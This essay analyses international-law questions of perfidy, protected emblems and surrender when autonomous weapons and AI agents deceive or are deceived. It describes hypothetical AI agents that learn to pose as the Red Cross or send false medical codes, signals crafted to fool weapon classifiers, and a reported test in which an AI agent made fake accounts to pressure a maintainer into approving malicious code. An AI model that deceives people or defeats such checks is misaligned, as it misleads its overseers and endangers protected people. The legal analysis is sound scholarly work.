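The compliance paradox is a serious problem for Price. He argues that a wider rule would only protect an army's trust in its own computers. But he ranks keeping enemies from exploiting soldiers' respect for protected people as the most important purpose of the ban on perfidy. When an army relies on machines to show that respect, an enemy that exploits the machines gives the army the same reason to become less careful as one that exploits its soldiers.

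The convoy also supports the functional reading better than the pacemaker does. The weapons in the convoy scenario hold fire because their software applies a rule of the law of war. A pacemaker's software checks where an update came from and contains no rule about whom to spare in war. As Price points out, when a pacemaker accepts malware, it is not because it has classed the malware as a protected civilian.

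Two of the article's three authors, Kwik and Velenczei, had earlier favoured the human-confidence reading. In 2024 Kwik wrote that machines "cannot be fooled into anything", although he recognised that a lawyer could treat a weapon as an extension of its user's will. Velenczei argued in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, in August 2025, that belief, confidence and trust require a conscious mind. She discussed Boothby's example, in which a weapon is programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag and an enemy shows one in order to attack. She concluded that the capacity of autonomous AI to be deceived under Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible" on current understandings, but noted an emerging debate over whether the law should treat a machine's functional decisions as a form of belief. The 2026 article argues that existing law already allows this.

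### Three versions of the convoy

Suppose a false signal causes a machine to show the label "medical" on a screen, and the human operator sees it and cancels the strike. This is perfidy on both readings, because the signal deceived a person about legal protection, even though it did so through a machine. Kwik and Velenczei both thought perfidy was easier to establish when a system has a human operator. The human-confidence reading is harder to apply if the screen shows only "do not engage", since the operator may hold fire without any belief about why.

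If no human sees the label, as in the original scenario, the attack is perfidy under the functional reading but not under the human-confidence reading. It may still be unlawful under either reading, because falsely using a recognised medical signal is improper use under Article 38. That breach would be the same if nobody had died, so Article 38 does not cover the killing itself. Vehicles that imitated only the movements of a medical evacuation, without a recognised signal, might break neither rule under the human-confidence reading.

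The readings differ most if the vehicles transmit apparently random noise that only the enemy's classifier labels "medical convoy". On the human-confidence reading, this is not perfidy, and it is not improper use either, because noise is not a recognised signal. On the functional reading, it is perfidy if the sender designed the noise to produce that label. It is harder to say that noise "invites" confidence, because no observer could recognise the invitation. But if enemies often used such noise, armies would stop trusting any "medical" label from their classifiers, and real medical convoys would lose protection.

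White and colleagues accept that such signals make it harder to separate perfidy from ruses and electronic warfare. The sender's aim can help distinguish them. An army that only wants its vehicles to escape detection might accidentally cause them to be labelled "medical". Kwik suggests that intent to abuse the law is easier to establish when an army knowingly forces a protected label. Without that intent, the noise would not be perfidious on either reading.

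### A machine that learns to pose as the Red Cross

In a 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider an AI agent that defends a military computer network. The agent learns by trial and error which actions best achieve a goal, such as reducing successful attacks. It might find in past data that attackers target the ICRC less often, or read online that the ICRC has legal protection. If disguising the network as the ICRC's would deter a law-abiding enemy, the agent might do so using its ability to set up decoys, for example by creating a fake website that displays the red cross. Its operators might neither order the deception nor know about it.

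This scenario is hypothetical. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the nearest observed behaviour. In a July 2026 test by the institute, an AI agent made fake accounts to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, although nobody had instructed it to deceive.

The disguised network would rarely involve perfidy, because a purely defensive trick does not normally kill, injure or capture anyone. Even if it did, the operators' lack of intent would rule perfidy out. Kwik and Wiese still consider it improper use, because the ban on misusing protected emblems is absolute. Their initial assessment is that the ban applies even though the operators neither intended nor foresaw the misuse. They quote a legal commentary that calls any improper use a breach "whether or not deception was consummated". That covers a deception that fails, but it does not directly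 address one that no human intended, so their conclusion remains open to challenge. They also suggest that it makes no difference whether the fake website deceives a human analyst or an enemy AI.

The agent could probably lawfully make the network look civilian, which Kwik and Wiese compare to camouflage as long as its role is purely defensive. Whether it could imitate an enemy network depends on whether the ban on enemy insignia covers only attacks or also, as Article 39 states, efforts to shield military operations.

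It is also unclear which digital identifiers count as emblems. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether an email that falsely appears to come from an "@icrc.org" address breaks the rule on emblems. The words "Red Cross" are a clearer case because the First Geneva Convention expressly protects them. In another part of its scenario, CCDCOE considers an army that hijacks an aid app called "e-Red Cross" and uses it to send civilians to block a bridge. It finds an arguable breach of the rule on emblems, but no perfidy, because the message deceived civilians and not the enemy. An agent that displays the ICRC's emblem or the words "Red Cross" therefore breaks the rule more clearly than one that only copies the ICRC's internet traffic.

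Developers could reduce the risk by training the agent not to imitate particular signs, domains and addresses. Kwik and Wiese warn that this is technically difficult to combine with trial-and-error learning. They also recommend authenticated digital emblems.

### Whose intent counts?

The lack of intent matters more when an AI system attacks. Suppose an armed drone learns to get past enemy air defences by sending a medical identification code, and then kills soldiers. Velenczei's argument about the mental states of a deceived machine also applies to a machine that deceives. If the drone has no mental states, it cannot intend to betray anyone, so the intent must come from a human. White and colleagues look for it in the people who designed, deployed or directed the system, and they exclude tactics the system discovers that no human foresaw.

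The case is simple if a designer programs the false code or a commander orders its use, because the drone is then a means of carrying out a human plan. If nobody intended or foresaw the deception, there is no perfidy, although under Kwik and Wiese's reasoning, using a recognised medical signal would still be improper.

Many cases would fall between these two. If a commander learns from mission records that his drones have started sending medical codes and then launches them again, he could hardly claim that he did not intend the next deception. A less clear case is a developer who rewarded the drone for any tactic that worked and never checked whether it would misuse medical signals. White and colleagues leave open what degree of foreseeability or recklessness the law should require.

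A state could also claim that a deception it wanted was an accident of training. To test that claim, investigators would need access to the system, the expertise to understand its capabilities, and information about earlier design choices. The accused state would probably control much of this evidence. Article 37 leaves open whether a court should judge intent from outward circumstances, so a court might instead infer intent from how the state trained the system and how often it used the tactic.

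The perpetrator may be hard to identify when both sides use AI. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby imagines an AI defence system that interferes with an enemy's AI weapon and causes it to attack civilians. He asks whether the perpetrator is the person who fired the weapon or the person who interfered with it, and whether international criminal law can sensibly apply to such a case.

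## Can autonomous systems recognise protected emblems and surrender?

The false medical convoy deceives a system that already recognises medical signals and spares the vehicles that send them. Such a system must perform three separate tasks: detect an emblem, judge whether it is genuine, and recognise legally protected people who carry no emblem, such as civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers. A camera that only detects red crosses will also detect forged ones, and it will not identify a wounded rifleman as protected.

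### What an emblem does in law

A red cross on an ambulance shows that the law protects the vehicle, but the protection comes from the vehicle's medical role. Annex I to Additional Protocol I, which regulates emblems and signals, states that its rules do not themselves establish a right to protection. An ambulance is therefore still protected if mud covers its red cross, or if its commander has ordered the crew to cover the emblem to avoid revealing a nearby unit. Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck does not protect the truck. A medical vehicle loses its protection if its side uses it to harm the enemy, but normally only after that side has ignored a warning.

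A weapon's failure to detect an emblem does not make an ambulance a lawful target. The attacker may still not have broken the law, because soldiers can make honest mistakes about what they are shooting at. With an autonomous weapon, the question is whether the people who chose to use it made such a mistake. If they knew its sensors could not detect a painted cross and sent it where ambulances were likely to be, they could hardly call the result an honest mistake.

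### Which sensors miss a painted emblem

*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) points out that a painted emblem appears only in visible light. Many weapons find their targets by other means. Thermal cameras measure heat, and radar responds to shape and material. The Excalibur artillery shell uses satellite navigation to reach its target, so an emblem there would not affect its flight.

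The SMArt 155 is an artillery shell that finds its own targets. It scans the ground within about 150 metres using infrared, radar and a radiometer, which measures natural microwave emissions. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks without human confirmation if two of the three match. A red cross on a vehicle changes none of these properties, so an armoured ambulance built on the same chassis as a troop carrier could match on all three.

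Ordinary cameras can miss emblems too, because of low resolution, bad weather or an obstacle in front of the vehicle. Hinck and colleagues show a photograph of two British FV434 armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics. Small attached emblems are almost the only difference between them. Several other vehicles, including the Boxer, have both fighting and medical versions.

Additional Protocol I already allows medical units to identify themselves with more than painted emblems. They may use lights, radio signals, electronic markings such as radar beacons, and emblems that are visible in infrared. They can also send a hospital's coordinates to the warring parties, but Hinck and colleagues observe that attackers have hit medical facilities even after receiving their coordinates. They cite the 2015 American air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan,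 which killed 42 people.

### An emblem for several frequencies

Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that weapons could detect across several parts of the electromagnetic spectrum. It would combine passive signs, which a sensor can detect without the vehicle transmitting anything, with active signals such as a reply to radar. The weapon would use machine learning to help interpret what it received. The German defence ministry funded the work.

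The idea suits cruise missiles and large drones, which often carry several sensors. It would do little for a grenade dropped from a small drone, since such grenades usually have no sensors, although the drone's camera might help. Armies would also have to program their weapons to hold fire on detecting the emblem. An active signal also reveals the location of the ambulance, and possibly that of the troops its crew is treating.

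A new emblem could also be copied as easily as an old one, unless the receiver had some way to check it. Hinck and colleagues therefore consider encrypting and authenticating the signal. Better sensors do not remove the need for authentication, because detecting a signal does not show that it is genuine.

### Why better detection does not expose fakes

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 genuine ambulances and 10 fakes with identical emblems pass a weapon whose classifier detects 90 percent of emblems. It detects the emblems on 180 genuine ambulances and misses 20. It also detects the emblems on 9 of the fakes, because they look the same as the genuine ones. Of the 189 emblems it detects, 180, or about 95 percent, are on genuine ambulances.

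| Genuine ambulances | Fakes | Detection rate | Genuine ambulances missed | Share of detected emblems that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 90% | 20 | about 95% |
| 200 | 10 | 99% | 2 | about 95% |
| 200 | 200 | 90% | 20 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate to 99 percent cuts the expected number of missed ambulances from 20 to 2, but the share of detected emblems that are genuine stays at 95 percent. If *G* is the number of genuine ambulances, *F* the number of fakes and *d* the detection rate for both, that share is *Gd* / (*Gd* + *Fd*), which simplifies to *G* / (*G* + *F*) because *d* cancels out. With 200 fakes, the share falls to 50 percent however good the sensor is.

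An army in that position might be tempted to ignore the emblem, and the perfidy rule exists to prevent that loss of trust. If the army fired on every vehicle its classifier labelled an ambulance, half the vehicles it hit would be genuine ambulances.

Authentication can raise the share of accepted emblems that are genuine. Suppose a check rejects 90 percent of the 200 fakes and accepts every genuine ambulance. At a detection rate of 90 percent, the system would accept 180 genuine ambulances and 18 fakes, so about 91 percent of the accepted emblems would be genuine. But if one in ten genuine ambulances had a broken transmitter, the check would reject 18 of the 180 detected. Including the 20 that the system missed, 38 genuine ambulances would go unrecognised. The law would still protect all of them, so an army could not treat a failed check as permission to fire.

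### The authenticated digital emblem

The ICRC is developing an emblem of this kind for computer networks, called the Authenticated Digital Emblem (ADEM). Kwik and Wiese recommend it in their Lieber Institute article on AI agents that might pose as the Red Cross. It relies on digital certificates, which let a recognised authority vouch for the holder of a secret cryptographic key. The holder uses the key to sign a statement, such as a claim that a particular server belongs to a hospital, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. An impostor would need the key to sign a new statement, so a signed statement is harder to fake than a picture of a red cross.

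Kwik and Wiese consider it extremely unlikely that an AI agent would fake such a sign. When they wrote in December 2025, the emblem had recently been tested at a CCDCOE exercise. They were still urging medical services and the guardians of cultural property to consider adopting secured identifiers, so they evidently did not regard the practice as established.

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key made a claim, but not that the claim is true. A state could certify one of its own military servers as a hospital, or someone could steal a key. Attackers must also be able to check the emblem easily and in secret, because they would probably skip the check if they had to reveal themselves to a network before attacking.

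The digital emblem could not mark most of the people the law protects. A hospital can maintain a certificate for its servers, but a soldier who has just been shot cannot obtain one, and civilians have no emblem. A physical beacon with similar authentication could help identify an ambulance, but a weapon would still have to recognise the wounded and the surrendering from their appearance and behaviour.

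### How general-purpose models marked protected people

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* on 17 November 2026. The report tested whether 14 general-purpose AI models would identify targets for a weapon. The models included systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

For one test, Vals AI built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers and armoured vehicles alongside civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. The company placed almost 200 camera views in the scene to imitate attack, bomber and observer drones, then asked the models to mark military targets. Most of the drone images were artificial, though some tests used real footage.

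Vals AI found that the models "often" marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses and GPT-6 Astra in 6 percent, but these figures count any target, including tanks, not just protected people and vehicles. A low figure may only mean that the model often declined the task, so it does not show that the model can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier.

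A second test used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children, according to Vals AI. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models given the same instructions never did. This test measures error more clearly than the drone figures because it concerns one civilian building. But it covers only one site, and the OpenAI models' result could reflect caution about the task as well as better recognition.

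In a third test, models reported whether drone images showed any people. After each positive report, Vals AI showed the model an image of the aftermath of a strike, and most models continued the task even after seeing casualties. In one case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's written reasoning noted an apparent "scene with casualties", but its answer recorded only that a human was below. The answer format covered whether people were present, not whether the law protected them, so a weapon that used the answer would not have received the sign that they might be wounded.

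The tests are weak evidence about weapons already in use. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of war, and did not ask the models to decide on strikes. It also considered general-purpose models impractical for live targeting at the time, because they responded too slowly and needed more computing power than a weapon could carry. A military classifier trained for one task might make fewer of these mistakes, or different ones.

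Such models could still affect weapons indirectly. Vals AI warned that developers could use the models to label large amounts of battlefield footage and then train a smaller targeting system on the labels. If the labels marked surrendering soldiers as targets, the smaller system could learn to do the same.

### Recognising surrender and wounds

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a person whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. This includes anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded or sick to defend himself, provided he refrains from any hostile act and does not try to escape.

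Neither surrender nor incapacity corresponds to a single visible feature. A soldier may surrender by raising his hands, dropping his rifle or waving a cloth, but a soldier with raised hands may also be climbing a wall or signalling to a friend. A man lying still may be wounded, asleep, dead or taking cover. A wounded man who is still shooting is a lawful target. The system therefore has to judge what a person intends or is able to do, often from a few seconds of video.

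The words "should recognise" are also hard to apply to a machine. If they referred only to what the weapon's sensors could detect, an army could reduce its duties by buying cruder sensors. It makes more sense to ask what the people who planned the attack should have expected, including whether anyone in the area was likely to surrender and whether the weapon would detect it.

This problem already arises in Ukraine. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw only drones until he surrendered. A soldier in his position may be able to signal surrender only to a drone's camera. A pilot watching the feed can interpret his gestures, but if the drone selects targets by itself, its software must interpret them.

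In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an army could ethically use an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise surrender if its targets had little time to surrender between launch and impact. Armies already use ordinary shells, which cannot turn back if the enemy surrenders while they are in the air. Sparrow expected weapons that operate for long periods to remain controversial until they could recognise surrender reliably. On this view, a shell that searches for a target for a few seconds is less of a problem than a drone that searches over a trench for half an hour.

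The roboticist Ronald Arkin is more optimistic. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers, because they do not have to shoot first to protect themselves and do not act out of fear or anger. Recognition alone does not guarantee restraint in humans either. Hinck and colleagues mention a human-controlled drone in the war in Ukraine that dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier.

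Arkin's argument shows better how machines could exercise restraint than how they could recognise surrender. A machine that does not fear for its life could wait for a clearer sign of surrender, but waiting helps only if the machine can eventually interpret the sign. Waiting is also limited in practice, because a small drone can fly for only about 45 minutes and cannot take a prisoner. The ICRC is sceptical of the wider claim that technology makes war safer for civilians. Its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) says that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks.

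An army could announce a standard gesture for surrendering to its drones, which a classifier could learn more easily than every possible sign of surrender. But an enemy could fake the gesture, and better detection would not expose the fakes, just as it would not expose an ambulance misusing a protected emblem. The army also could not lawfully attack a soldier who had never heard of the gesture but clearly showed in some other way that he was surrendering.

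### Machines already selecting targets

Some weapons may already make these decisions without a human. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted drones found no communication equipment that would let an operator control them. Without it, nobody could call off an attack after seeing a white flag through the camera.

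Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukraine also tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Neither account establishes whether the drones could recognise surrender. CSIS still describes human oversight as critical to Ukrainian decisions to attack.

Human oversight helps only if the person has time to check the target. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to check a target from a list of 37,000 that a decision-support system had helped produce. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice an emblem in a clear image, but it leaves little time to work out whether someone is wounded or has stopped fighting.

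### Proposed rules for autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 they instructed a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. A month before the conference, the ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) called on states to set rules.

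Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends human supervision and limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies may use them.

If autonomous weapons were banned from targeting people, they would no longer have to detect whether a soldier on foot was wounded or surrendering. The ban would not cover a shell like the SMArt 155, which searches for vehicles, so an armoured ambulance's safety would still depend on the shell's sensors or on a rule against firing it where ambulances were likely to be.
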